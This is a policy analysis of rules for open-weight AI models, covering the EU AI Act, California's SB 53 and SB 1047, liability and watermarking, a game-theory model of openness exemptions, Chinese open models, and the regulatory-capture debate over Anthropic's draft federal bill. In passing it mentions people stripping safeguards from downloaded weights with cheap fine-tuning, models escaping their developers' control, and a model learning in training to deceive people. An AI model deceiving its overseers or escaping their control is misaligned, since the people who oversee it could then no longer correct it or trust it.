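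The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most people who adapt an open model use less than a third of its original training compute and so do not become providers. This threshold applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that if the original developer trains its own model further, the result counts as the same model.

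A startup could use up to 1.1 × 10^24 operations to adapt DeepSeek-V3 without becoming a provider. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that much computing costs about $770,000, far more than most fine-tuning.

The margin shrinks when the original developer keeps its computing total secret. If a modifier can't reasonably estimate that figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the general threshold, or 3.3 × 10^22 operations, for a model without systemic risk. That much computing costs about $23,000. A startup could therefore become a provider because another company refused to publish its total, and it wouldn't realise that it had any duties unless it knew the rule.

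### Open weights under California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) does not exempt open weights. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights requires the same transparency report as selling access. The report for smaller developers is shorter, and a nonprofit could write it in an afternoon.

Some duties stop applying once a developer publishes its weights. A large developer's framework has to describe how it secures "unreleased" weights, which excludes weights that anyone can download. A download that the licence permits is not unauthorised access, so it can't be a reportable theft.

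Other duties are awkward to apply to open weights. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from its discovery, but the law does not require developers to look for incidents. A company that sells access might notice an attack in its logs, while an open-weight developer might read about it in the news or never learn of it. The law also counts a "loss of control" that kills or injures someone as an incident, although a developer that publishes weights deliberately gives up control. And because large developers must follow their own frameworks, a company that has promised to monitor all its users would have to change that promise before releasing weights.

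SB 53 does not make a developer liable for what other people do with its model, although California nearly imposed that liability. Its absence matters far more to open-weight developers than any of the law's paperwork.

### Shutdown and modified copies in SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Critics feared that this duty would extend to copies on other people's computers, which would have made open release impossible. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a LessWrong post, describes an amendment that redefined "shutdown". Under the final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), the duty covered only training runs and copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would have needed to be able to shut down models on its own servers but not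 on anyone else's.

The rules on modified copies were a bigger threat. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, would cause a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. When testing the model, the developer would have had to consider what others might do by modifying it, including removing its safeguards, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. The developer also could not have used its licence to shift liability to users, because the bill voided any contract term that did so.

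Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains why this worried Meta. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it to comply. If Meta were held responsible for those versions, its only safe option might have been to stop releasing open weights. Some of the bill's supporters accepted this consequence and thought a company should not release a model it could not make safe in other people's hands.

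The bill would have covered few open models at first. A model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have reached $100 million at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, almost four times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. This effective threshold would have risen further as computing became cheaper.

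People who adapted models had more protection. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model had no obligations, and no agency could lower that threshold. The bill's definition of a derivative uses the same figure, apparently by mistake. Read literally, that definition covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so it would have excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few thousand dollars.

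Newsom gave a different reason for the veto in his message, warning of a "false sense of security" because the bill covered only large and expensive models, regardless of how people used them (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the focus on large models.

### Liability and watermarks

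The liability in SB 1047 was an output duty. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues focused mainly on such duties in their Stanford policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), where they argued that liability for downstream harm would probably damage open developers disproportionately. They developed the case in a 2024 *Science* article of the same title, noting that policies can affect open models unevenly even if they never mention them.

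The argument is mainly that open-weight developers can't control how people use their models after release. Suppose developers are strictly liable, a model will lead to $20 million in expected harm, and $1 million spent on monitoring users would prevent 90% of it. A company that sells access to the model spends $1 million on monitoring and pays for the remaining $2 million of harm, for a total of $3 million. An open-weight developer can't monitor its users however much it spends, so it faces the full $20 million and will withhold the model unless releasing it is worth more than that.

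Liability makes the developer of a free model pay for harm it helped cause, which an economist might say is how liability should work, but the developer receives little of the model's benefit. If the model causes $20 million in harm and startups and researchers gain $100 million from it without paying, society is $80 million better off with the release, but the developer still has good reason to cancel it. A closed developer selling to the same users would face a much smaller mismatch because it would receive some of the gains as revenue.

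Duties on *content provenance*, the marking of AI-generated material so that others can identify it, create a similar problem. Text watermarking software typically works as the model writes, slightly favouring a secret subset of the possible next tokens at each step. A detector later checks whether those tokens appear too often. For images, a separate program often adds the watermark after the picture is finished. Someone who has the weights can skip either step. Developers can train some watermarks into the weights, but further training may remove them.

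California's SB 942 requires large providers of image, video or audio generators to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the hidden marks. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that legislators delayed the law from its original start date in January 2026. Losing the licence might stop a company with a reputation to protect, but the copy of the model on its computer would still work.

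The burden depends on each law's wording. An open developer can't meet a duty to guarantee watermarks, but it may be able to meet a duty to take reasonable steps. It also has fewer ways than a hosted service to comply with the EU's ban on tools for sexual deepfakes, because it can't filter what users generate, though it can remove nudity from the training data before release.

The EU's output rules also contain exemptions. Its new Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product and sells it is liable for defects in the whole product, so if a startup sells a product built on a volunteer's model, the startup, rather than the volunteer, is liable for defects in the model.

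According to AcaWiki's summary, the Science article *Considerations for governing open foundation models* found little evidence overall that open models are riskier than closed ones or older technology, except when it comes to sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Image generators use far less computing than frontier language models, so a rule with a high compute threshold would miss the harm for which the evidence against openness is strongest.

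### When an exemption changes a developer's decision

Liability may push developers to keep models closed, and legislators might hope that an exemption from other duties would persuade them to release the weights. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) uses game theory to study when such an exemption works. In the game, a *generalist*, such as Meta, owns a general-purpose model of performance *α₀*, and a *specialist*, such as a legal software startup, can fine-tune the model to a higher performance *α₁*.

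The regulator moves first, choosing a threshold *θ* for how open a model must be to earn the exemption and a penalty *p*, which is what the rules cost a developer whose model falls short. The game then has three steps.

1. The generalist and the specialist bargain over revenue. The generalist's share from a closed model is *δ*.
2. The generalist chooses an openness *ω* between 0, which means no release, and 1, which means that everything is public with no limits on use.
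3. The specialist decides how much to improve the model.

Revenue equals *α₁*, the final performance. The generalist's payoff is

*[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p*

where *p* disappears if *ω* is at least *θ*. The bracket contains the reputation it gains from openness, at a rate *ε*, and its share of sales, which falls as the model becomes more open. The next term is the cost of documenting and releasing the model. The term with *c* is the cost of running it for customers, which also falls with openness because users run their own copies.

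Openness makes improvement cheaper for the specialist, whose best choice is

*α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2*

With *α₀* = 1, *c* = 0.01 and revenue split equally, the specialist improves the model by about 0.25% at an openness of 0.01 and by about 19% at an openness of 0.5.

The generalist meets the threshold only if the exemption saves it more than openness costs. Qiu and colleagues derive the condition

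*p > θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁]*

With the same numbers, a reputation rate of 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 and *α₁* close to 1, the exemption has to be worth about 0.7, or 70% of the model's revenue. The figure is so high partly because of the assumption that releasing weights properly is expensive. The better the model, the more the exemption must be worth, and this general pattern depends less on that assumption.

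For a weak model, the right rule can make both the generalist and the specialist better off. In one example, with *α₀* = 0.1, the generalist would keep the model almost fully closed without a rule. A suitable penalty leads it to open the model, the specialist then improves the model substantially, and the generalist bargains for a large enough share to gain as well. With *α₀* = 1, a rule can still produce more openness and a better final model, but the specialist gains at the generalist's expense. If the threshold is too strict relative to the penalty, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, and both lose. In the extreme case, the generalist withdraws the model.

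Europe's exemption looks too small to persuade a leading company to release its weights. It mainly saves the cost of documentation, and The Future Society estimated the cost of documentation and a quality system together at €360,000. A company that earns €50 million from a model would not give it away to save less than 1% of that. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations don't qualify for the exemption. It still lowers costs for universities and nonprofits that would have published anyway.

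The game reduces openness to one number, although definitions of it differ. Under Singapore's framework, an open model should come with enough code and data to retrain it from scratch, while many companies call a model open if they publish its weights. The game also has only one generalist, so it doesn't cover developers who release weights to undercut a rival. Finally, it treats openness as generally beneficial, though Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator must also weigh the safety risks.

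### The case for duties before release

Those risks lead some researchers to the opposite conclusion. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that flaws in a published model spread to everything built on it and that its developer would be "powerless to backtrack". Suppose criminals could use a newly discovered ability to do $10 million of damage a month. A company that sells access to its model could block the ability in two weeks, after about $5 million of damage. If criminals kept using downloaded copies for three years, the damage would reach $360 million.

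A developer has real control over an open-weight model only until it publishes the weights. A later lawsuit or fine would not remove the copies, so a duty to test the model before release may be the only one that can prevent the harm. Process rules also suit open developers better in one respect, because a developer can finish a list of tests before it publishes, whereas a duty to control later use never ends and is beyond its power.

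The tests would have to measure what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for misuse, because its refusals mean little if people can remove them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model. Even these tests might miss an ability that people discover a year later with better tools.

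Bommasani and colleagues reply that regulators should focus on *marginal risk*, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. If three equally capable models are already available to download, blocking a fourth prevents very little harm and removes a competitor. This is a strong objection to heavy duties on developers who follow others, but a much weaker one to duties on the first developer to release a model with a dangerous new ability, since nothing comparable is available yet.

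### Washington's decision to monitor

The US government considered these arguments in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the weights of "currently available systems" (NTIA (2024)). It proposed collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on the results, and left open restricting some classes of weights later. The agency acknowledged that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future open models, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

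Much of the evidence it called for has since become available. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology found that Zhipu's model had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model so far. The House Homeland Security Committee, which recounts both findings, concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The committee has a political interest in stressing the threat from China, but the institute's assessment supports this conclusion.

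In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports that the committee cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals can use open weights for serious attacks, but not how much open weights add to the risk, because the attacker might have succeeded with a different model.

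The US government has still not restricted published weights in general. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes its approach to Chinese models, as of October 2026, as procurement bans, technical defences and support for American alternatives. The government has acted faster against hosted American models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that when the June export directive restricted foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality. The government could cut off access this way only because Anthropic still controlled the weights.

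### Which rules bind Chinese developers

The strongest open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese. A rule on open weights that binds only American and European developers would therefore not cover the most capable ones, and customers might switch to them.

| Rule | Chinese developer that publishes weights | Western company that builds on those weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Bound if it places the model on the EU market; fines are hard to collect without European assets | Usually exempt, but can become the provider if the developer excludes the EU |
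| California SB 53 | Bound above 10^26 operations; fines only above $500 million in revenue | Exempt unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Mostly exempt if it offers a general-purpose model | Bound if it sells or uses the model for covered decisions |
| Liability in American courts | Hard to sue and harder to collect from | Easy to sue |
| China's rules on generative AI | Bound if it offers a service to the public in China | Not bound unless it offers a service there |

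As written, the process rules treat Chinese and American developers alike. SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and does not mention nationality. It may not cover any Chinese open model, because efficient developers can stay well below that threshold. No Chinese model on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 was known to exceed it. An equally efficient American developer would also be exempt, so the law gives China little advantage for now.

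The EU's lower threshold matters more. Epoch listed ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu among the developers above 10^25, so some of their models would be subject to systemic-risk duties in Europe. The Commission could order such a model off the market, and a site like Hugging Face would probably remove it, but people who had already downloaded the weights would keep them.

A Chinese developer can also try to avoid the EU's rules through its licence. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models has excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. According to Freshfields, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product that it sells there, that company becomes the provider. A startup could then be responsible for documenting a model that it did not train, without access to the developer's records.

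Output rules that apply to users affect American and foreign developers more equally. A landlord in Denver owes rejected applicants the same explanation whether the software runs on an American model or a Chinese one, so neither developer gains an advantage. Developer liability affects them less equally, because a victim could sue Meta in California but might be unable to collect a judgment from a company with no American assets. A liability rule like SB 1047's would therefore have fallen most heavily on American open-weight developers, even if its wording covered everyone.

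This imbalance would come at a bad time for them. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese models at the price and performance customers want. It attributes the popularity of Chinese models to low prices, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, and says state support helps their developers sustain heavy losses. In Qiu and colleagues' game, such support acts like a high reputation reward, so the developer has reason to release weights whether or not a Western regulator offers an exemption. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports a similar concern about the export restriction that halted Anthropic's models for two weeks. That restriction applied to hosted models, but customers who lost access could switch to downloaded Chinese weights, which no government could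 disable.

The Chinese government has more power over future open-weight releases than any Western regulator does. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government has not decided how to use that power. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and cooperation in AI, but also for security and "controllability". According to the House committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, startups in Europe and America that build on Chinese models would eventually need a new supplier.

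## Are large AI companies using regulation to keep competitors out?

Free open-weight models compete with the products that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell, so a rule that discourages the release of open-weight models could also protect those companies' sales. Some critics think this is the purpose of frontier AI rules. They accuse the leading companies of *regulatory capture*, which means shaping the rules they must follow to their own advantage.

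### What the charge has to show

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because governments have the power to keep new firms out. Part of his evidence was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be lower where trucks were a bigger threat to the railways and higher where many farmers had trucks. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so the limits reflected a legitimate concern about road damage as well as private interests.

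In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money, if the rule also raises its rivals' costs. When rivals pass those costs on to customers, the market price rises by Δ*p*. A leader that sells *q* units gains if

*q*Δ*p* > Δ*C*

where Δ*C* is what the leader itself pays to comply. For a company with $10 billion in sales, a $2 million compliance bill pays for itself if prices rise by 0.02%. It is therefore a weak defence for a large company to point out that a rule would cost it money too. But the leader gains only if its rivals' costs rise or some of them leave the market. A law that exempts those rivals does neither directly.

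To show that an AI rule is a case of capture, a critic needs evidence that:

- established companies sought the rule, or the part of it that helps them
- the rule burdens their rivals more than it burdens them
- safety does not explain the rule's design

Lobbying for regulation is weak evidence that a company is trying to keep competitors out, because companies sometimes ask for rules that benefit everyone. A rule could also burden some companies more than others without anyone intending it to.

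### The accusation in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable AI models. President Biden signed his executive order on AI that October. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, called the order "a clear case of regulatory capture" in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. He imagined a government in the 1970s that let only IBM build large databases, under rules IBM had helped to write. Everyone else had to keep their databases small or accept burdens that no startup could bear.

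Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and others of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture", according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden's AI executive order slams small entities* (2023). He predicted that a few companies in China and on the American West Coast would control AI. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source.

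The order did not create the licences that Altman had proposed, and President Trump revoked it a month before the release of the first known model above its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The Washington Examiner article said small companies fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 might cross the threshold if the government added their computing to Meta's. To do so, a startup would have had to add more than a hundred times the computing Meta used to train the largest Llama 2 model. Meta trained that model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

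The order therefore put almost no burden on small rivals. Its critics had a better case about what might follow, since it also directed officials to study the risks of open weights. In 2024 the NTIA concluded that study and recommended against restricting them. The critics also had interests of their own. LeCun's employer was giving away Llama, Ng ran a fund that builds AI startups, and Sinofsky was a board partner at a16z.

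### Which companies backed which laws

Large companies have opposed the strictest process rules, which they should have supported if they wanted such rules to keep competitors out. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to SB 1047 in 2024, as did a16z. OpenAI also opposed the much milder SB 53.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 less than a week before the legislature's final vote, becoming the first major technology company to do so (Perlo, 2025). Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and it praised the exemptions for startups. The law would therefore cost Anthropic little, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. But the $500 million revenue threshold is the part of SB 53 that is hardest to explain by safety, since low revenue doesn't make a developer's dangerous model any safer. That threshold helps small companies,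 so the case for capture is weak here.

Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Governor Newsom signed it. Collin McCune, who leads government affairs at a16z, saw some merit in the law but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI, which he thought would squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies. The law's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, and McCune did not explain how a law with that threshold would have those effects.

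OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed New York's RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed the softened version, and both asked for a federal law. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor, when he ran for Congress. The fund planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to support candidates who favour lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Most of this money came from people who wanted fewer rules on AI, some of whom have a stake in OpenAI.

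OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the plan as "reverse federalism", meaning that it would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI already has to obey California's laws, so this would add little to its costs. a16z also wants a national standard, including some transparency about models. Google has left much of the public argument to trade groups such as NetChoice, which counts Google and Meta as members. NetChoice objected to the audits in the Great American AI Act draft, but a trade group's position is weak evidence of what any one member wants.

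Apart from Anthropic, these companies mostly resisted strict process rules, accepted mild ones once they were law, and then asked for a single national version. They seem to have been trying to limit regulation more than to use it against competitors, though a law that copies what the leading companies already do can serve both aims.

### Whom Anthropic's draft bill would cover

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic had been promoting those proposals since June, so an established company was clearly seeking this regulation.

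David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, responded the next day. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He objected to its threshold of 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he added on November 30 that this is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, and that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb.

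In its published framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Sacks's argument leaves out the second condition, the revenue or spending threshold. If the bill uses the same definition, as Anthropic's description implies, most startups would be exempt. The table applies three sets of rules to five invented companies.

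| Company | EU systemic-risk duties | SB 53's heavier duties | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million in AI revenue, $60 million in research | Yes | No | No |
| Well-funded laboratory: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, no revenue, $1.2 billion in research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software company: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $800 million in AI revenue | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficient leader: 9 × 10^25 FLOP, $10 billion in AI revenue | Yes | No | Yes |
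| Oil company: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 billion in total revenue, $50 million from AI, $500 million in AI research | Yes | Yes | No |

Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), a critical analysis from a Chinese business site, counts only five companies that meet the framework's conditions today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That count is probably too low, because Nvidia and ByteDance had both trained models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025 and probably spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Even if a dozen companies met the conditions, the framework would cover only a small part of Silicon Valley.

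Sacks's word "eventually" makes his claim more plausible. Performing 10^25 operations may now cost only about $3 million, so in time the compute condition will exclude few serious AI companies, and the financial condition will almost entirely determine which ones are covered. AI sales are growing much faster than inflation, so more companies will pass $500 million each year. But a company with that much revenue is no longer small, and the illustrative $2 million compliance cost used earlier would be 0.4% of its sales. Anthropic's proposals go further than SB 53, adding outside evaluators and a security programme to protect weights and training systems, but even a $10 million compliance cost would be 2%.

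Some companies that investors still call startups would be covered. In July, Sacks mentioned Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Thinking Machines, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Both had built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Cursor announced in late 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, so it would probably meet the financial condition. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first funding round, led by a16z, and would meet the condition if it spent half of that on research in a year.

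The framework covers developers of models "requiring more than" 10^25 operations but does not explain how to count training when one company builds on another's model, so it is unclear whether either company would meet the compute condition. California counts only the operations that a developer used itself. Without a similar clause, Cursor might have to add the Chinese developer's operations to its own. This is the most specific version of Sacks's objection, and legislators could resolve it by adding a sentence to the bill.

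Anthropic has not answered him directly. After the leak, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied to four criticisms of the draft, but none was about the draft's effect on startups. The closest to an answer is McCandlish's argument that a lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A threshold of 10^25 also has a safety justification, because one of 10^26 misses most of the Claude models released in 2026.

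Anthropic has also proposed exempting more companies from transparency rules. An earlier proposal set the revenue threshold at about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The new one sets it at $500 million, the same as California's. A company trying to burden smaller rivals would have had little reason to raise the threshold.

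### Where Anthropic's proposals could hurt rivals

The framework is more likely to hurt competitors who release open weights or learn from other companies' models. It suggests letting an agency act against a covered developer if its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with active safeguards. A large open-weight developer such as Meta can't control downloaded copies, so the same model could pass as a hosted service but fail as a download. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so it would not face this problem. But people can remove safeguards from downloaded weights, so a legislator who cared only about safety might well write the same rule.

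Anthropic also wants channels for developers to warn the government and each other about "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on another model's outputs without permission. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities to models without safeguards. It also helps competitors catch up, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to want this provision even without a safety benefit.

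In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Anthropic denies that it wants a ban, but Masnick argues that its position would remove what makes these models useful. Sacks has gone further, claiming that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". Nvidia is not neutral either, because it sells chips to the companies that train and run open-weight models.

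Sacks wants product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability without a size threshold could be worse than government approval for the startups and open-weight developers he wants to protect.

### The complaint from safety advocates

Many advocates of stricter AI rules attacked the draft for the opposite reason. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

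The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

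Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The company being evaluated could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators could certify their own qualifications, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

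The draft would also override the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, though not laws on child safety or civil rights. Hashim notes that it would prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Because the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, only Congress could make the rules stricter. But he thinks the draft's provisions on companies' security, escaped models and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

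In these respects the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own framework. The framework recommends measures against "evaluator shopping", such as assigning highly rated evaluators at random, and suggests exploring a licensing system. It opposes overriding state law unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. But the framework had already listed court approval as one possible check on the government, so its inclusion in the draft was no surprise.

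In a reply quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Cimino conceded some of this. He said Anthropic would rewrite the pre-emption section so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful legal test for blocking models but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He pointed out that the 50-person and $1 billion figures came from California law, and said it was probably time to reconsider them. The US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figures in its definition of catastrophic risk.

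Mowshowitz thinks the government must be able to block a dangerous model before arguing about it in court, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. That argument is strong for the most dangerous models, but a hostile official could abuse the same power, and Anthropic has reason to fear this. Huxiu traces the ban on action by other agencies to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a security risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance and lethal weapons. The export restriction that halted Anthropic's models in June gave it another reason to worry, although Cimino wrote that the draft would leave export controls in place.

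Sacks and the safety advocates both accuse Anthropic of serving itself, but a company trying to shut out competitors would want a very different bill from one protecting itself from the government. Anthropic's draft fits the second motive much better. A company trying to shut out competitors would want as many rivals as possible to need expensive audits from a short list of licensed evaluators. The draft would allow cheap audits, which would make compliance easier for newcomers too. It would also make blocking a model difficult, which would protect developers of every size. Overriding state frontier laws would mainly help large companies, but only because those laws put few duties on small ones.

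### Access and motive

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on December 7 that some congressional offices had asked for legislative text and that his team had gone beyond what it was supposed to do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. By that account, Amodei had not read the text. If so, the draft is poor evidence of his motives, but it is still evidence of what the company's lobbyists thought worth asking for.

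Huxiu suspects a financial motive, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and a predictable federal law would reassure investors. The incentive is real, but the timing of the leak does not prove that motive, since Anthropic had kept the draft confidential and Politico published it. Anthropic could also want the rule for several reasons at once, such as believing that frontier AI is dangerous, fearing the government and hoping to sell more to cautious customers.

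Large companies can influence these laws in ways that a startup usually can't. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been working on another AI safety bill, and Semafor reports that frontier laboratories and advocacy groups were commenting on its text before the public could read it. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* (2026) summarises a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic later put the senators' agreement on hold. That would be remarkable influence for one company, but it is unclear from the summary whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

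American antitrust law is little help in finding out why companies lobby. In a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned for laws to hurt trucking companies, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not forbid genuine lobbying, even when its purpose is to harm competitors. A startup that suspects Anthropic or OpenAI of lobbying for that purpose would therefore struggle to sue on that basis, and the emails that might show why either company wanted a rule will probably stay private.

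## Can a rule reach the largest developers without burdening small and open ones?

Congress has to decide which companies a federal AI law should cover, and a compute threshold alone no longer reliably sorts developers by wealth or by the danger of their models. In 2023, the biggest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a threshold at that level would have exempted smaller developers automatically, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* pointed out. But 10^25 operations may now cost only about $3 million, and some of the most capable models take fewer than 10^26 to train.

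### The case for regulating the company

In a 2025 paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing the trigger on the company instead. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale, and Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after they wrote the paper. Much of their argument is against the two alternatives, rules triggered by a model and rules triggered by a use.

They accept that the law often has to use proxies, but they think training compute is a bad one. OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out, and it was probably trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. A company can also run dozens of small models as a team, which may be as dangerous as one large model.

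Training compute is also hard to define. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and legislators would have to decide whether the wasted compute counts. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of that use might count as training. A company might also use a covered model to discover a better design, then use that design to train another model with less compute than the threshold. Legislators could settle each of these questions, but states might settle them differently, so the same model could be exempt in one state and regulated in another.

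A law could base its coverage directly on dangerous abilities, but researchers disagree about which ones matter and how to measure them. The abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it. This last objection is strong because the public depends heavily on developers' own tests.

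Some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A highly capable agent without secret information about pathogens could become dangerous when combined with a weaker model that has it. A rule that applies to individual models would miss these risks and would have to specify when an updated model counts as a new one.

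Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use-based rules mainly because such rules come too late for the most worrying frontier risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can't detect or fix the problem and may be its victims. Legislators would also have to predict how people will use a technology that keeps gaining abilities.

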